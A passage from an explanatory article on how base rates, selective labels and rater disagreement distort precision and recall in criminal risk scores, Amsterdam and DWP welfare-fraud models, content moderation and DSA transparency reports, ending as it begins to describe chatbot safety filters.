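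If police missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the ratio between the base rates would be right even though both were too low. Suppose instead that a Black defendant who reoffends has a 90% chance of arrest within two years and a white one has a 75% chance, that only people who reoffend are arrested, and that a high score doesn't affect the chance of arrest. Dividing each group's measured figures by its invented chance of arrest gives its figures for reoffending.

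| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rearrest rate | 51% | 39% |
| Implied reoffending rate | 57% | 52% |
| Measured precision | 63% | 59% |
| Implied precision for reoffending | 70% | 79% |

About 60% of the gap in base rates would then come from the label. Northpointe's defense would also fail, because flagged white defendants would be more likely to reoffend than flagged Black defendants. For the label to explain the whole gap, Black reoffenders would have to be about 30% more likely to be arrested than white reoffenders.

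That is easy to believe for drug crimes, given how unevenly Oakland's police made arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes how the bias enters a score. Someone who lives in a heavily policed neighborhood is more likely to be rearrested, so a model that uses the neighborhood predicts arrests better. But it wrongly suggests that the person will commit more crime.

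Victims often report violent crimes and can sometimes describe the attacker, so researchers often treat arrests for these crimes as a less distorted label than arrests for other crimes. Fogliato and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this by comparing how often violent offenders of each race were arrested. For assault and robbery, white offenders were generally more likely to be arrested. One explanation they consider is that police put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes against Black victims. In that case, arrest data would understate violence by Black offenders and make the gap in base rates look too small.

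So the bias can run in either direction, depending on the offense. The finding on violence is uncertain, because the team's statistical models gave different results for different samples of crimes. Arrest rates also varied widely enough by place and offense to make some groups, such as sex offenders, look far less risky than they are. A single correction for "police bias" can't fix a label that mixes drug possession, burglary and assault.

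Using only violent arrests also has drawbacks. They are much rarer, which leaves fewer examples to learn from and lowers precision. ProPublica found that 61% of the people COMPAS flagged for any new crime were rearrested, but only 20% of those it flagged for violence were rearrested for a violent crime. Both kinds of rearrest data also exist only for people who were released, a problem that is worse for welfare fraud.

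None of this shows that judges would do better without a score. Defendants with high COMPAS scores were 3.5 times as likely to be rearrested as those with low scores, and Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical tools tend to outperform professional judgment. But comparing accuracy with arrests as the label can favor whichever method better predicts police behavior.

### British risk scores and the homicide project

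British courts and prisons use similar tools, called OGRS and OASys. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that the best model for predicting rearrest over a year or two is right just under 70% of the time, which is unimpressive given how common rearrest is. If 60% of a group were rearrested (an invented figure), a tool that flagged everyone would be right 60% of the time.

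The same study describes a common defense of these tools, which is that two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same score, whatever their race. But if police are more likely to arrest one of them for the same behavior, equal records don't mean equal conduct. The defense assumes that arrests reflect both people's conduct equally well, which is the point in dispute. Statewatch, a civil liberties group that opposes such tools, reports in *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* that the Ministry's own research found the OASys predictors worked less well for Black offenders than for white ones.

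Statewatch also obtained documents about a project on predicting who will kill. The ministry began it in 2023 with the Home Office and two police forces, and Greater Manchester Police supplied data on 100,000 to 500,000 people. The data covered victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects, and included information on mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry has renamed the work "sharing data to improve risk assessment", according to a Guardian article reproduced by Statewatch (2025). The ministry called it a study to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide", as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews, but the documents mention "future operationalisation".

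Homicide is a much better label than arrest for any crime, since few killings go unrecorded. Statewatch argues that police data will still build racism into the model. Home Office figures for the year to March 2018 show that Black people were 8.0 times as likely as white people to be homicide suspects, and 4.7 times as likely to be victims. Because the number of victims hardly depends on police decisions, bias in choosing suspects is unlikely to explain the whole difference in suspect rates, though it could explain some of it. The model's inputs are a separate problem, because previous arrests and contacts with police still reflect where officers were looking.

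The better label has a far lower base rate. Suppose that 50 of 500,000 people in such a database would kill someone in the next year, and that a model caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag 40 future killers and about 5,000 other people, for a precision of 0.8%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision only to about 7%. A researcher looking for risk factors could still learn something from such a model, but a probation officer who acted on its flags would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the people flagged.

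## Welfare-fraud scoring: labels that exist only for those investigated

Records of welfare fraud have even larger gaps than records of rearrest. An office usually learns whether a claim was honest only by investigating it, and it investigates few claims. Statisticians call these records selective labels. A fraud model trained and tested on them can score well while missing most of the fraud.

Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city built it with unusual care, tried it out in 2023 and then dropped it. The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on personal data that it could not legally share.

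### What Smart Check learned from

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over this screening, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them. The model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose scores are easy to explain. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

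The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which is not the same as fraudulent. The Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry, *Researchworthiness*, explains that an application may need more research when its information is incomplete or ambiguous. The city admitted that this labeling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

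The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the whole population. Even the negative examples were people the city had seen some reason to investigate, so the model had no examples of applications that nobody had questioned.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said more than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. This appears to conflict with the training set, in which more than half the cases were positive. Either the two figures cover different investigations, or the positive label includes applications that deserved investigation even though no wrongdoing was found.

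### The bias tests and the correction

The city tested the first model in 2022 and found that it treated groups differently. Lighthouse Reports published the figures in the first four rows below for this model, and the last two rows follow from them.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
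| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 44% | 59% |

The city chose to equalize the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant. By the false positive rate, it was 70% more likely to do so, but by the false discovery rate, its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the base rates differ. Here the base rates depend on whom caseworkers chose to investigate and how they labeled the results, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the caseworkers' decisions.

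The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, even though nationality was not among its inputs. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the past cases used to train it. Among investigation-worthy cases, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and being worth investigating. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the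 retrained model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Smart Check flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of those found in the first tests. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

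The number of flags is the easier result to explain. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low because investigation-worthy cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. The odds formula shows roughly how large this effect is. If half the training cases were positive and the scores were accurate there, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. If 7% of all applications were worth investigating, the odds before scoring fall from 1 to 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives odds of about 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To select people with at least a 56% probability of being worth investigating, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

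This calculation probably overstates the problem. It assumes label shift, but the non-cases in the training data had already attracted an investigation, and ordinary applicants would tend to score lower than they did. The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows the true rate.

Why the bias reversed is less clear. The correction may have fitted the old data too closely, or the applicants may have changed. Some of the gap between men and women could also be chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17% of the women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in eleven. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing because the city could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate.

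### A good score on the wrong people

An invented example shows how much selective labels can hide. An office receives 10,000 applications. Caseworkers choose 700 for investigation, and investigators find problems in 350. The office then tests a model on those 700 applications. The model flags 350 of them, 280 correctly, so its precision and recall are both 80%.

The office now runs the model on all 10,000 applications, and it flags another 400 people among the 9,300 whom nobody investigated. Its real performance depends on how many problems there are among those 9,300. The table assumes that the model catches 20% of them, compared with 80% in the test, because it learned only from the kinds of problem that caseworkers already looked for.

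| Share of the 9,300 with a problem | Cases nobody has found | Recall on all 10,000 | Precision on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 80% | 37% |
| 1% | 93 | 67% | 40% |
| 3% | 279 | 53% | 45% |
| 5% | 465 | 46% | 50% |

The test gives 80% and 80% in every row, so the office can't use it to work out which row applies. If the caseworkers missed nobody, the model's recall is as high as the test shows, but most of its flags are wrong. If they missed many people, more of its flags are right, but it catches fewer than half of all cases.

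The office will learn the model's precision once it investigates everyone the model flags. As with Lavender, it still won't learn the recall. Retraining the model on its own flags can create a feedback loop like the one in the policing example.

### Checking people at random

The remedy is to investigate some people regardless of their model score or a caseworker's opinion of them. Suppose the office picks 500 of the 9,300 at random and finds problems in 15, or 3%. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 1.7% and 4.9%, so caseworkers missed roughly 160 to 460 cases. The office can then rule out the first two rows of the table.

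The same audit also investigates 485 people who did nothing wrong and whom nobody suspected, more than the 350 whom the caseworkers had investigated needlessly. It gives only a rough estimate of the model's recall. If the model had flagged three of the 15, its recall in this group could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%.

An office can reduce the burden with lighter checks, such as asking for one document instead of visiting the home, but it will then miss some problems. It should also keep investigators from knowing which cases were chosen at random, because they may search harder when they think a computer flagged the case. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which could have supplied labels for all of them, but the city later wanted to avoid that intrusion.

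A random audit also lets the office fairly compare what a model and caseworkers would have decided about the same people. The Amsterdam pilot may not have allowed that comparison. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two directly. But according to Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model.

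### Fraud, mistakes and paperwork

An audit supplies missing labels but can't settle what the label should mean. Suppose an office finds that it has paid someone €300 too much because its records leave out a part-time job. The person may have hidden the job, misunderstood the form, or reported the job to an official who failed to enter it. The overpayment looks the same in all three cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions separates these causes into fraud, claimant error and official error in *Fraud and error in the benefit system*, but its staff have to judge which one applies in each case.

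In Amsterdam, an investigation could end in a rejected application, a lower benefit or a request to correct the paperwork. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients and advocates, told the city in 2022 that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm was therefore "disproportionate". If half of a model's flags led to a correction and a quarter of those corrections involved deliberate fraud, its precision would be 50% for errors and 12.5% for fraud.

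The difference matters most when the office punishes people. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system, MiDAS, that could accuse claimants of fraud automatically. Press accounts of a state review give a false discovery rate of about 93% for some 22,000 of these automated findings, which would leave about 1,500 correct. The Pulitzer Center puts the total number of people falsely accused at 40,000. If many of the accusations began with a real mismatch between two records, MiDAS may have been fairly good at finding mismatches and still almost useless as evidence that anyone had lied.

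In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials and software both classified small errors as fraud. The tax authority used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents, and could demand a whole allowance back over something as minor as a missing signature. It wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The risk profiles could have looked accurate if the authority had tested them against its own fraud findings, because those findings also counted small errors as fraud.

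These categories also leave out errors that cost the claimant money. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. An investigator checking for overpayments would have no reason to label these people.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

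DWP has used a machine-learning model since 2021 to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which people can get while waiting for their first regular payment and must later repay. Staff review the requests the model rates as high-risk and decide whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports on the model's performance in the year to March 2025, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

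DWP uses a form of random audit in which staff also receive some requests that the model rated as low-risk, without being told the rating or that the model sent them. Staff refused high-risk requests 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample, which DWP says combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample was high-risk and DWP did not reweight it, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the high-risk half alone would make the sample's refusal rate at least half the high-risk rate. So the sample presumably reflected the real mix of requests, and 2.9 is roughly the model's precision divided by the base rate.

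The 2025 assessment gives neither percentage, but it contains enough information to estimate an upper limit on precision. DWP put fraud and error on advances at between £0 and £60 million, or at most 7.5% of their value. If at most 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, precision was at most 2.9 × 7.5%, or about 22%, so at least about 78% of flagged requests were legitimate. This limit is rough because DWP's estimate measures money, not requests, and may leave out fraud that other controls had already stopped.

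The model's recall is far less certain. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP's top official, Peter Schofield, told MPs in December 2025 that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, or about £1.6 million a year, by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then refused. Of the fraud that other controls missed, the model caught about 3% by value if another £60 million a year went undetected, and all of it if nothing did. Schofield explained that DWP has no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure fraud in advances (quoted in Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The random sample of low-risk requests could supply an estimate, but only if it were large enough and staff checked each request thoroughly.

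DWP counts a flag as correct if a member of staff refused the advance. But the person can ask again, and a refusal doesn't automatically end the underlying benefit claim. So some of the people counted as fraudsters may later have received the benefit legitimately.

DWP also compared groups of claimants. A figure of 2 in this table means twice as likely as in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
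|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP regards a result as good if both figures lie on the same side of 1. This test is weak, since the result for couples passes even though a flag on a couple was right only about a quarter as often as a flag on a single claimant. The results for older people and foreign nationals fail, and DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce those gaps. DWP could not test for race, sex or disability because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions.

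By Amsterdam's measure, the British model was at least 2.27 times as likely to wrongly flag a foreign national as a British national, a much larger gap than the 22% between women and men in the pilot. DWP has kept its model, which is easier to defend because a wrong flag has milder consequences. When staff approved a flagged request, the typical delay was one day, though that can still matter to someone who has asked for an advance to pay for food.

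The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter without further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). DWP sent MPs a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026, with a letter from its permanent secretary (2026).

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and how many of those referrals were upheld. The minister gave no figures, but said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That can be true if a staff review of an advance request doesn't count as an investigation. DWP is now testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select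 Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Caseworkers and untargeted checks

Administrators have a reasonable case for using such models. An office that must look for fraud will investigate mostly honest people if it chooses them at random. At a base rate of 3%, it would have to investigate about 3,230 innocent people to find 100 cases. A model whose flags are right 2.9 times as often as random selection would reduce this to about 1,050. DWP argues that demanding full evidence from everyone before paying an advance would slow down every legitimate claimant.

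Amsterdam's officials made a similar argument. Bodaar said the city had "wrongly harassed people" in the many investigations that found nothing. The city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection each year. It spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm.

The pilot undermined this case for Smart Check, because the model increased the number of investigations without making them more successful. The pilot didn't rule out a better model, since the threshold was badly set and the trial was short. It also didn't show that caseworkers are fair. The city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model was more likely to wrongly flag in the pilot.

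Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision, and that their process "has characteristics like bias". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this, but she did not see that as a reason to add an algorithm. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

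## Content moderation: scoring against labels people disagree on

Online platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules against hate speech, harassment and other harmful content. People who have read the whole post still disagree about whether it is hateful, and more investigation often won't settle the question. This differs from welfare fraud, where the office may never learn a fact such as whether an applicant hid a job.

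### How votes become a label

To test such a classifier, a company or research team usually writes a definition, shows each post to several raters and treats the majority's answer as the true label. Suppose five raters judge each of 1,000 comments, with these invented results:

| Votes for "toxic" | Comments | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 10 | Toxic |
| 3 of 5 | 40 | Toxic |
| 2 of 5 | 150 | Not toxic |
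| 0 of 5 | 800 | Not toxic |

By majority vote, 50 comments are toxic, a base rate of 5%. The base rate would be 1% if the label required a unanimous vote, and 20% if one vote were enough.

A classifier that matches every majority label has perfect precision and recall against those labels, but it does much worse against the individual votes. Raters cast 250 votes on the 50 comments it flags, and 170 of those were for "toxic", so its precision is 68%. Its recall is 36%, because raters cast 470 "toxic" votes in total and the other 300 went to comments that the majority cleared.

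Raters disagree often in real datasets. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that they disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 posts from HateXplain, a collection of posts labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. In a separate test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts split raters only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The raters agreed that these posts were bad but disagreed on how bad, and a platform that bans hate speech but allows insults has to make that distinction.

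The base rate also depends on which raters the company hires. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), one of six raters labeled 34–37% of TikTok items as anti-immigrant, while the others labeled 16–29%.

### Separating opinion from noise

Some disagreement comes from raters who misread a comment or click the wrong button. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to remove this noise and then score classifiers against each rater's stable opinion. Their main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million comments, each judged by 4 to 10 raters. The method has four steps:

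1. Find raters who judged the same comment twice, and count how often they contradicted themselves. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability p each time, two answers differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. Calculate p separately for comments with different levels of disagreement. On comments split about six to four, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 17.6%.
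3. Correct the votes. If a share q of raters voted "toxic", the corrected share is (q − p) / (1 − 2p). A 60% vote becomes about 65%.
4. Draw about ten labels for each comment in the corrected proportions, and score the classifier against all of them.

The table shows the results for a real model and for an imaginary one that always predicts the majority label. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so guessing gives 0.5.

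| | Against the majority label | Against stable opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Real model: AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Real model: precision | 52.7% | 51.4% |
| Real model: recall | 82.7% | 49.9% |
| Majority predictor: AUC | 1.000 | 0.734 |
| Majority predictor: precision | 100% | 77.4% |
| Majority predictor: recall | 100% | 49.4% |

The paper's summary describes a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, but 0.95 is the score of the best published model at the time and 0.73 is the imaginary classifier's. The fair comparison is the real model's drop from 0.973 to 0.726.

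That model's architecture is now outdated, so its scores are only of historical interest. The majority predictor's scores depend only on the raters, so newer software doesn't change them. Gordon and colleagues treat these scores as the best any classifier could achieve, which is right for accuracy but not for AUC. The majority predictor answers only yes or no, so a model that ranked comments by the share of raters who find them toxic would have a higher AUC.

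The correction is also incomplete. On 577 comments that some raters had judged at least three times, it closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy measured from single answers and accuracy measured from raters' most frequent answers. The corrected scores may therefore still be too low. But noise can't fully explain low scores, since the same method gave a majority predictor 99.7% accuracy on the meanings of ambiguous words and 62.6% on the credibility of news articles.

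### Raters who would accept either answer

A rater may also think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable, because the post lacks context or the definition is vague. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that a question with only two permitted answers hides this. If a share q of ratings are "toxic" when raters must choose, and a share β of the remaining raters would also have accepted "toxic", then

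share of ratings that accept "toxic" = q + (1 − q) × β

When q and β are both 10%, the share is 19% instead of 10%. The relative difference can be much larger for a rare category. If q is 0.1% and β is 1%, the share is 1.1%, eleven times the share based on forced answers.

The team tested this on 11 rating tasks, using eight language models as judges in place of human raters. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the single answers people were forced to choose, and Mistral Small ranked second worst. When the team counted every answer a person might have accepted, Mistral Small was best and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. Both models are now old. The ranking also rests partly on an assumption, because the team had no human data on which answers people would have accepted and instead tried a range of values for β.

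Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option with instructions on when to use it, or asking raters to mark every reasonable answer. For existing data, they found that asking both kinds of question about 100 items worked almost as well as having full information.

### A rule, a distribution or a jury

Evaluators can deal with the remaining disagreement by having trained staff label posts under one written policy. This suits platforms because they must either keep or remove each post, and users can read a published rule and appeal when the platform misapplies it. But people can still disagree when they apply a written rule. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech barely improved their agreement, and another in which expert moderators of a Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

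When violations are rare, a high rate of agreement can hide disagreement about which posts are violations. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raters agreed more than 97% of the time on whether a post was a scam, but their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Suppose two raters each flag 200 of 10,000 posts, with 53 in common. They agree on 97% of posts, nearly all of which neither flagged, but each rater flags only about a quarter of the posts the other flags.

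Another approach keeps all the votes and tests whether the classifier can predict how they split. This discards no opinions, and the platform can send divisive posts to human moderators. However, the platform still has to make one decision about each post. If 40% of people object to a removal, they will still object even if the classifier predicted that correctly.

Predicting disagreement is also difficult. *Venire* (2024), which sends likely disputes to a panel of moderators, distinguished high from low consensus with 70–73% accuracy. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a signal that had helped find comments whose toxicity was disputed did no better than chance at finding disputes among 7,599 comments rated for hate speech (AUC 0.52). The same model recognized the hateful comments fairly well (AUC 0.81). A platform therefore can't assume that a signal that finds disputes in one category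 will work in another.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing explicitly whose opinions count. Their model predicts how individual raters would vote, and the operator decides which kinds of people sit on a simulated jury. Suppose a comment refers to a minority group, and 70% of that group find it toxic but only 20% of other users do. With one member of the group among twelve jurors, the expected share of votes for "toxic" is 24%. With eight, it is 53%, a majority, so the comment comes down.

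The argument for choosing a jury is that a dataset's labels already reflect the views of whichever raters the company hired. In a test described by Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, moderators chose juries more diverse than the original pool of raters, which changed 14% of toxicity decisions. But an operator can pick jurors to get a preferred verdict, and a few jurors can't speak for a whole group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes varied attitudes within communities toward slurs that some members have reclaimed.

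### A new policy for the same posts

When a written policy determines the label, the platform's owner can change the label overnight. On January 7, 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed them "hateful conduct" rules. Schneider (2025) documented in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that the new text expressly permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Fortune (2025) reported that Holocaust denial and blackface remained banned.

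Removing a post that called gay people mentally ill could therefore be correct on January 6 and a mistake on January 8. Suppose a classifier removes 1,000 posts, 850 of which break the old rules, and the new rules allow 200 of those 850. Its precision falls from 85% to 65%, even though the classifier and the posts are the same. Adjusting for the new base rate alone won't correct this because, as in the watchlist example, the change isn't pure label shift.

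Meta also said at the time that it believed 10–20% of its removals were mistakes, according to FIRE, an American free-speech group that welcomed the changes. That is a false discovery rate, which implies precision of 80–90%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision" at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Enforcement may well have become more accurate, but the two estimates are based on different rules, so their difference doesn't measure any improvement.

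People also disagree about whether the new rules are better. EFF, a digital rights group, supports reforms that reduce mistaken removals but condemned the change that allows more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Critics of the new rules think some posts that Meta now counts as wrongly removed should have come down.

### Estimating prevalence from views

Platforms can't check every post, so they estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content. Staff draw a random sample of views, label the content seen in each, and divide the number of views of violating content by the sample size. A post with a million views is far more likely to enter the sample than one with ten, so the result measures how often people see violations and can't be used as the base rate among posts.

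Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credited its use of large language models for the drop. At the lower rate, a simple random sample of 100,000 views would contain about 75 violations, and chance alone could move the estimate between roughly 0.06% and 0.09%. A range as narrow as Meta's would require more than a million views, or a sample that oversamples likely violations and corrects for the oversampling.

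Labeling errors matter more at such low rates. If the true prevalence is 0.075% and reviewers catch every violation but wrongly label one harmless view in 2,000 as a violation, the estimate rises to about 0.125%.

Prevalence also depends on the policy. Once Meta allowed users to call gay people mentally ill, views of such posts no longer counted toward the prevalence of hateful conduct, even if people saw just as many. Meta is also changing how it measures prevalence. It said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports would use AI tools to help. If those tools overlook the same posts as the AI that removes content, Meta will neither remove those posts nor count them in its estimate.

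### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report these for each official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a common template with fields for each system's accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct. The instructions for these fields don't specify whose judgment counts as correct, or how to find the violations a system missed, which a company must know to calculate recall.

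The first reports to use the template cover July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compiled the figures for eight platforms. Every error is either a missed violation or a wrongful flag, so accuracy A, precision P and recall R together determine the share of violations among the items tested:

share of violations = (1 − A) / ((1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P)

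The last column of the table applies this formula to five of the platforms.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100%, which is impossible |

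Facebook's error rate, taken as one minus accuracy, is close to zero, and TikTok's is 8.2%. The two rates aren't comparable because the sets of posts behind them seem to have had very different shares of violations. Facebook's figures are consistent with a set that was nearly all harmless, where a system that never removed anything would have been at least 99% accurate. TikTok's figures imply a set that was nearly all violations, where removing everything would have been about 96% accurate, compared with the system's actual 91.8%.

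The gap between TikTok's 93.8% recall and Facebook's 52% probably comes from how TikTok calculated its figure. *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, from Mobile Marketing Reads, gives the same 93.8% as the share of violating content that automated systems handled before any human review. If TikTok used that share as its recall, it counted only violations that somebody eventually found. Facebook's recall may look worse because Meta tried to count violations that its systems had missed, though the figures alone can't confirm this.

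A system that removed nothing would also score YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%, and YouTube's recall suggests that its system removed almost nothing. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of posts. They may be averages over several systems, and such averaging could distort the other rows as well.

The template also interrupted comparisons over time. TikTok (2025) advertised an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and its apparent error rate then rose tenfold in six months. But the later report counted comments for the first time, and total removals rose from 27.8 million to about 112 million, so there is little reason to think moderation became ten times worse. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave breakdowns for all 24 official languages, so on most platforms an overall average could hide poor performance in smaller languages.

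### What successful appeals measure

Users in the EU can appeal against moderation decisions, and the European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed through their own complaint systems. That rate covers only appealed decisions, so it can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, which is a false discovery rate of 10%. If 30% of the people whose posts it wrongly removed appeal, and 5% of the others do, it receives 30 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. Reviewers who judge every appeal correctly will reverse 40% of the appealed removals, but the platform could also report that it reversed only 3% of all removals. The false discovery rate can't be worked out from either figure alone.

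These are selective labels, as in welfare investigations, except that here the affected users choose which cases are reviewed. The selection is even stronger in disputes that reach the independent bodies set up under the DSA. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved cases, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three quarters. That figure includes cases the user won because the platform never sent the content, so nobody had judged whether the original decision was right, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

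In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook advised that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy", as quoted in DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. They also asked for precision and recall. As with welfare claims, measuring both requires random checks, in this case of removed posts and of posts that stayed up. Users can complain when a platform refuses to remove something they reported, but these complaints don't cover harmful posts that nobody reported.

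## Filters on requests to AI models: very rare positives

Companies that run AI chatbots use classifiers to look for requests for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot wants something harmless, so even a filter that seldom makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the requests it flags.

### Two stages of screening

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has described its filters in some detail. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, present one that looks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

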